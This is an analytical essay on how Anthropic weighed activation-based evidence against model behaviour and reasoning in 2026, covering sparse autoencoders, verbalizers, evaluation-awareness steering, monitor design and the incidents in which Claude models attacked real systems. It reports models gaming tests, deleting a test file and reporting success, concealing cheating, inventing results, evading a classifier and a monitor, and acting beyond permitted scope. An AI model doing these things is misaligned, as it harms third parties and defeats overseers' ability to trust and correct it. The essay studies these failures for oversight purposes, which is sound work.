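Since April 2026, Anthropic has published several accounts of cases in which evidence from a model's activations conflicted with its conduct or written reasoning. The company didn't say it was applying a fixed rule in any of them, but its response in each case amounts to applying one.

### Investigating alarms from training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a search of training transcripts that started from the model's activations. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that each tend to respond to one concept. They chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behavior and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task). They then flagged each sampled transcript in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a reference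 set. An automated system grouped the flagged transcripts, and the researchers dropped those where the feature had a mundane cause, such as a story about a liar. People then read the most worrying groups.

In one flagged episode, a training task required the model to delete files. A bug left the model without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, but a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while the model considered it. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for ignoring a restriction it represented as a moral one might teach it to ignore other instructions. The alarm exposed a faulty training task but was not evidence of a hidden aim.

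The researchers used flags to decide what to investigate before reaching a verdict, and the threshold suited that purpose. A developer who tracked 20 independent features at this threshold would flag about 18% of ordinary transcripts, which is manageable if a flag only leads to a closer look but far too many if each flag blocks a release. The researchers never trained the model directly against the features, though they fixed some of the training problems they found in the search.

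A high score doesn't always mean more danger. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to finish a job and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When researchers strongly amplified that feature, the model searched for credentials less because it more often declared the task unsafe and refused. When they suppressed it, the model also searched less, but because the idea didn't come up and it used ordinary methods. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and its bad connotations. A rule that treats every high score as a bad sign would sometimes penalize a model for recognizing a danger.

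### When internal measures disagree with each other

Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer on Mythos Preview. The verbalizer is a language model that describes the activations at a single token in plain English. It can invent details, so the researchers gave more weight to concepts that appeared repeatedly in its descriptions, especially at several tokens.

The two tools sometimes gave different impressions. In one session, a safety classifier blocked the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed with the block, then planned to leave a gap where the user could add the setting later. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote this plan, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting round a check rather than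 a belief that doing so was wrong. That may be correct, but the company reports no experiment testing it.

In another case, a model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so the model deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, while the sparse autoencoder showed no sign of one. Anthropic accepted the verbalizer's result and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature.

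The company was stricter about evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. The verbalizer and a probe were only weakly correlated, and the company had more confidence in transcripts that both had flagged. So it accepted a single alarm in one case and looked for agreement in the other. Both choices can be reasonable, since a concept that recurs at many tokens is better evidence than one reading from a noisy probe. But a developer that chooses between these standards after seeing the results has the same freedom that worried the British water regulators.

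Internal readings can also support an innocent explanation. An early version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, so Anthropic judged that part an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the answer and widened its margin of error, explaining in its reasoning that this would look less suspicious.

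The written reasoning alone was enough to establish the concealment. The activations were more useful for judging whether the search that came before it was deliberate cheating or an accident. The features showed no sign of deliberate cheating, but that is strong evidence of an accident only if they usually detect such cheating, and nobody knows how often they do.

### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

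If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its clean audit reveals little about how it would behave elsewhere. Dropping the clean audit from the worked example raises the probability of a misaligned aim from 15% to 20%. The change is small only because the audit was already weak evidence.

Anthropic estimated how often Mythos Preview had this suspicion. In audit conversations that didn't openly mention testing, 7.6% of the model's turns showed evaluation awareness, most of it unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. When the researchers applied the same method to about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, they found signs of awareness in only seven (0.3%). The signs were nearly 30 times as common in tests, which suggests that the verbalizer was detecting something real. The comparison is imperfect because coding sessions are usually less dramatic than audit scenarios, and Anthropic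 notes that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes work.

The researchers next examined whether the suspicion affected the model's conduct. They wrote pairs of similar prompts in which an agent recognized that it was in a test in only one prompt of each pair. As with the sleeper-agent probes, the difference in activations gave a direction, in this case for awareness of a test. They also made one direction for sensitivity to monitoring and another for behaving differently when observed.

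They then inhibited each direction during the automated audit by subtracting it from the model's activations at every token. They subtracted about a tenth of the average size of the activations in the model's middle layer, roughly the most they could use before the model's output began to degenerate. Because the disturbance itself could have changed the model's behavior, they repeated the procedure as a control with directions unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

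Inhibiting the three directions made the model mention tests less often and behave somewhat worse. Its cooperation with human misuse changed most. Deception increased slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without inhibition. Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, so the effect size may differ in the final version.

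This is a good investigation because the suspicion could have made no difference. The result suggests that the ordinary audit made the model look slightly better than it was. A cautious developer could use the worse of the two audit scores, which would apply a weakest-link rule to two versions of the same measure.

Finding no change would have been less informative, because the inhibition might have failed to remove the model's suspicion that it was being tested. The controls can also fail, as they did when Anthropic repeated the experiment on Opus 4.8 and one of the meaningless directions reduced the model's mentions of testing about as much as the real ones did. The drop in mentions was therefore poor evidence that the researchers had removed the suspicion.

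### A model that called the real internet a simulation

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

In the most worrying incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

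In July Anthropic largely accepted that description and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It discounted most of the concern about the model's conduct because of what the model said about its beliefs. In September Anthropic withdrew this conclusion and said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said. The new assessment compared several kinds of evidence.

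| Evidence about Mythos 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| How its written reasoning treated each new piece of evidence | 72% simulated, 1% real, 27% no view |
| How separate copies of the model judged the same evidence, one piece at a time | 79% real |
| How often it admitted possible real-world effects when asked | About 88% soon after it chose its plan, near zero when it published the package |
| What it wrote after researchers added signs that the internet was real | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% |
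| What it did after researchers added those signs | It acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, with or without them |

The last two rows come from resampling, in which researchers edit a transcript and run the model again from that point. If the model had gone ahead only because it thought it was in a simulation, signs that the environment was real should have made it hesitate. These signs greatly changed what it wrote but had no clear effect on what it did. A blunt statement that a host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of those runs it then looked for a simulated way to upload it. So the belief in a simulation made some difference, but apparently only when the evidence against it was almost conclusive.

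The gap between the model's words and actions may have a cause other than concealment. When researchers reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came last, but in only 40% if three more of the model's own turns followed. Anthropic suspects that a kind of momentum biased how the model read new evidence. But the model's self-reports also depended partly on who it thought would read them. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question included a promise that its operators wouldn't see the reply, and in 13% otherwise.

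### How much the activations added

The researchers also read the activations with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which learns to compress the activation at one token into a passage of English and then rebuild the activation from that passage. As with the verbalizer, its output can include made-up details.

Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these, or 19%, the NLA's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. Anthropic gives no comparison rate for passages where the model had no reason for doubt, so nobody can turn the 19% into a likelihood ratio.

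Results from a second tool, the template lens, did include a comparison. The tool measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored higher than usual at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences that didn't. That ratio, about 1.4, would raise an initial 50% probability of hidden doubt only to 59%.

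Descriptions that suggest rationalization are even harder to interpret. They appeared in 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. But a model that argues for continuing is, in a sense, building a justification, so the NLA may just have described the text. The result was slightly clearer for an unreleased research model in another of the incidents. In 210 answers, it said that it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on with its task. Ten of these showed the signal, compared with none of the answers in which it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. However, in only 15 answers to that question did the model give the same assurance without then carrying on. If those 15 were the whole comparison group, there would be about a 48% chance of seeing no signals even if the underlying rate were the same.

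Anthropic called its readings of the model's activations inconclusive on their own. It trusts the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. In effect, it pools the measures using weights set by judgment, with a small weight on the activations. That seems right for evidence this weak, but the large weight on the model's own words is harder to accept, since they had misled the company in July. In practice, the September verdict depends heavily on comparisons that don't assume those words are true, such as the edited transcripts and the separate copies.

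The alarm raised by the models' conduct was plainly correct. The company concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but it found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

### A persuasive explanation can cancel an alarm

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. One of its systems reviews transcripts after the event, with Opus 4.8 as the first reader. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning from the transcripts, leaving the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

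The monitor had all the evidence but merged it into a single judgment, in which a confident explanation outweighed the actions. The effect resembles a zero veto. Scoring the actions separately prevents this because the explanation cannot affect their score.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor isn't enough by itself, though. The research model's actions looked so much like an ordinary exercise that the monitor would probably have missed that incident if the model had not noticed and described the harm it was causing. An any-alarm rule with two monitors, one that reads the reasoning and one that doesn't, would have caught all three incidents the company studied in depth. It would also raise more false alarms, and the company gives no figure for how often the second monitor would flag ordinary work.

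A strict alarm veto would also have worked. Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks can end a session after a single flagged turn, and they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript. But they also flagged many turns from before the models reached the internet, when the models were doing what the exercise required. Anthropic leaves these classifiers off during cybersecurity tests because they would interrupt so much of the intended work.

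### A faint alarm before release

Before the incidents, Anthropic had a weak warning about Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model, one with and one without exercises that taught it to respect boundaries, for instance by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The version trained without these exercises scored slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

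Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a branch of the model on a broader set of exercises and measured biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The branch averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

The decision was easier to defend at the time than it is now. A difference within normal variation wouldn't count as an alarm under most sensible thresholds, and the company had some weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Still, a follow-up test is worth running when it could change the decision, and a more precise test of the two versions could have done so here. The company instead let a clear gain in usability outweigh an uncertain loss in alignment, much as averaging lets good scores offset a poor one.

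The main audit before release did not detect misalignment this severe. It had not included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. When the company later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in normal use because the auditor tries to provoke bad behavior. Still, they show that a clean audit can depend heavily on which situations the auditors thought to include.

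### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". According to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the company did this because the incidents had made it less certain, though it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

This is the closest the company came to an alarm veto. The incidents were enough for it to withdraw the "very low" risk rating, regardless of the rest of the argument, but the veto applied only to the rating. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 with the risk still rated "low", giving the general public a version with extra safeguards and vetted customers a less restricted one.

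Changing the rating without rejecting the argument can be reasonable. The argument depends on the assumption that the company's tests would reveal most serious problems, and the incidents were evidence against that assumption. A developer that is unsure whether its argument is sound should report a higher risk than the argument implies.

The updated case for Mythos 5.1 instead lets other arguments compensate when one weakens. Anthropic acknowledges that its alignment evidence is somewhat weaker for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model for less time, but says this makes little difference because several other arguments support the same claims. A weakest-link rule would lower the overall rating in this situation. Anthropic's approach is reasonable if the arguments fail independently, but less convincing if several of them depend on the model behaving the same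 way in tests as it does elsewhere.

Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at hiding misconduct when told to. In one test, Anthropic instructed models to complete a harmful side task on a computer without alerting a monitor. With its extended reasoning turned off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 22% of attempts, the highest rate of any model the company has released. This makes the model's good behavior slightly weaker evidence that its goals are good, though it doesn't show that the model would hide misconduct without being told to.

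### Internal readings of Mythos 5.1

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave an NLA to an investigator model, which was a version of Claude. The investigator read transcripts and looked for places where the activations differed from what Mythos 5.1 had written, or went beyond what its behavior showed. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them. Anthropic had used a similar system on Opus 5.

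One transcript was a simulated emotional-support conversation covering many months. The user had come to depend heavily on the model, which declined to make major decisions for them and kept directing them towards a therapist and the people in their life. Nobody in the conversation mentioned a test, but at several points the NLA described the conversation as a graded exercise. Like the unspoken suspicion in the staged blackmail test, this finding is evidence about the audit more than about the model's aims.

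In another transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and compared two strategies. It reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. A careful reader could have caught this false claim from the transcript alone. The NLA's output also suggested that the model knew it was inventing the result, which makes simple confusion less likely.

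The card lists ten such patterns. In some, the model takes an unauthorized action after privately concluding that its environment is fake. In others, it breaks a rule it appears to recognize and describes the action as routine, or answers questions about its inner life while internally representing the answer as rehearsed. This last pattern is a direct reason for caution about self-report measures. Anthropic judged that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern and noted that they were consistent with earlier models.

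That verdict is plausible for an invented test result, which a model could easily produce to make its work look finished. The comparison with earlier models is weaker support, because one of those models was Mythos 5. If a whole series shares a fault, finding it again in the next model isn't reassuring.

The choice of transcripts also limits what the exercise could find. The investigator worked on transcripts that behavioral monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so this was an all-agree rule, in which an internal alarm could count only if the behavioral measure had raised one first. In the worked case, the audit would flag 300 of the 1,000 misaligned models and the probe would confirm 270 of them. The probe would also flag another 630 models that pass the audit if someone ran it on them, but under this rule nobody would, so the lone probe alarm that the worked case describes could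 never occur.

The real gap is probably smaller than this, because Anthropic flags transcripts instead of whole models, and one suspicious transcript is enough to prompt a review of a model's activations. But a model whose misconduct never looked suspicious would not get the internal check. Results from Opus 4.8 suggest that relying on outward signs can miss a good deal. Anthropic found written speculation about gaming a grader in about 0.1% of that model's training episodes, and internal signs of exploiting a grader in about 0.5% of the episodes it sampled. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, and some of the internal cases were harmless.

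Flagged transcripts are more likely to contain something interesting, so starting with them makes sense when reading activations takes a lot of compute. A developer could add a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If the investigator read 3,000 of these and found no alarms, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of unflagged transcripts would raise one.

Another limitation is that all the activations in the analysis came from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Later training may have removed some of these patterns, or it may have removed only their outward signs and left the internal states in place. Only activations from the final model could show which happened.

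### Should the response be fixed in advance?

Anthropic has a fixed response to one kind of internal alarm. In the public version of Mythos 5.1, a probe monitors the activations in all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cyberattacks to a second model. That model considers the probe's result when deciding whether to block the exchange. If it does, Opus 4.8 answers instead on most products.

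The company has published no comparable rule for an alarm about a model's own aims. Critics can fairly object that this leaves too much to judgment when commercial pressure is greatest. The people who want to release the model can see what an NLA reveals and then decide that it wasn't significant.

Anthropic's defenders can reasonably reply that the company was able to train its cyber classifiers on many examples of forbidden requests, and that a false alarm from them usually means only that the user gets a weaker answer. Nobody has a similar collection of real misaligned models, the error rates of NLAs are largely unknown, and a false alarm about a model's aims could delay a release for weeks. A strict rule might also discourage the company from looking at activations at all, or from publishing what it finds.

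These are good reasons not to let an NLA alone determine whether a model is released, but much weaker reasons to have no agreed procedure. A developer doesn't need to know a tool's detection rate to promise that someone outside the project will review certain alarms and that the model will stay restricted until they finish. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behavior, with clear criteria for what it will report and when. That would make it harder to ignore an alarm quietly, but it wouldn't determine how the company responds to one.

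### Judges from the same family

Anthropic relies on Claude models at almost every stage of these assessments. In the Opus 4.8 assessment, the previous model, Opus 4.7, summarized training transcripts and scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's written principles. A version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards was also one of the investigators in the audit. Models that learned from similar data in similar ways may overlook the same problems. If so, their agreement does not show that the verdict is right.

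Anthropic tests whether its judges favor Claude models by showing a judge the same bad transcript twice, attributed once to Claude and once to another developer's model. It found that Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude, but only by about 0.1 points out of 10. This result is reassuring about favoritism but doesn't address shared blind spots, because a judge that misses a problem will miss it whichever name is on the transcript.

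Comparing results under different conditions is a better safeguard. A judge that is always too lenient will be too lenient on both the original and edited transcripts, so the difference between its results can still be accurate. Anthropic has the most confidence in results of this kind. But the method fails when the judge's error depends on the content, as it did when Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled the monitor. A monitor from another developer might have made the same mistake. Giving several companies' models the same transcripts would be a fairly easy way to find out, and Anthropic has published the one from Mythos 5.

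People can also check the judges. Anthropic's researchers read flagged outputs, though they couldn't verify every classification by hand. The company has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. METR will be able to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. If METR reaches different conclusions from the same transcripts, the differences will give some idea of how many errors Anthropic's judges share.
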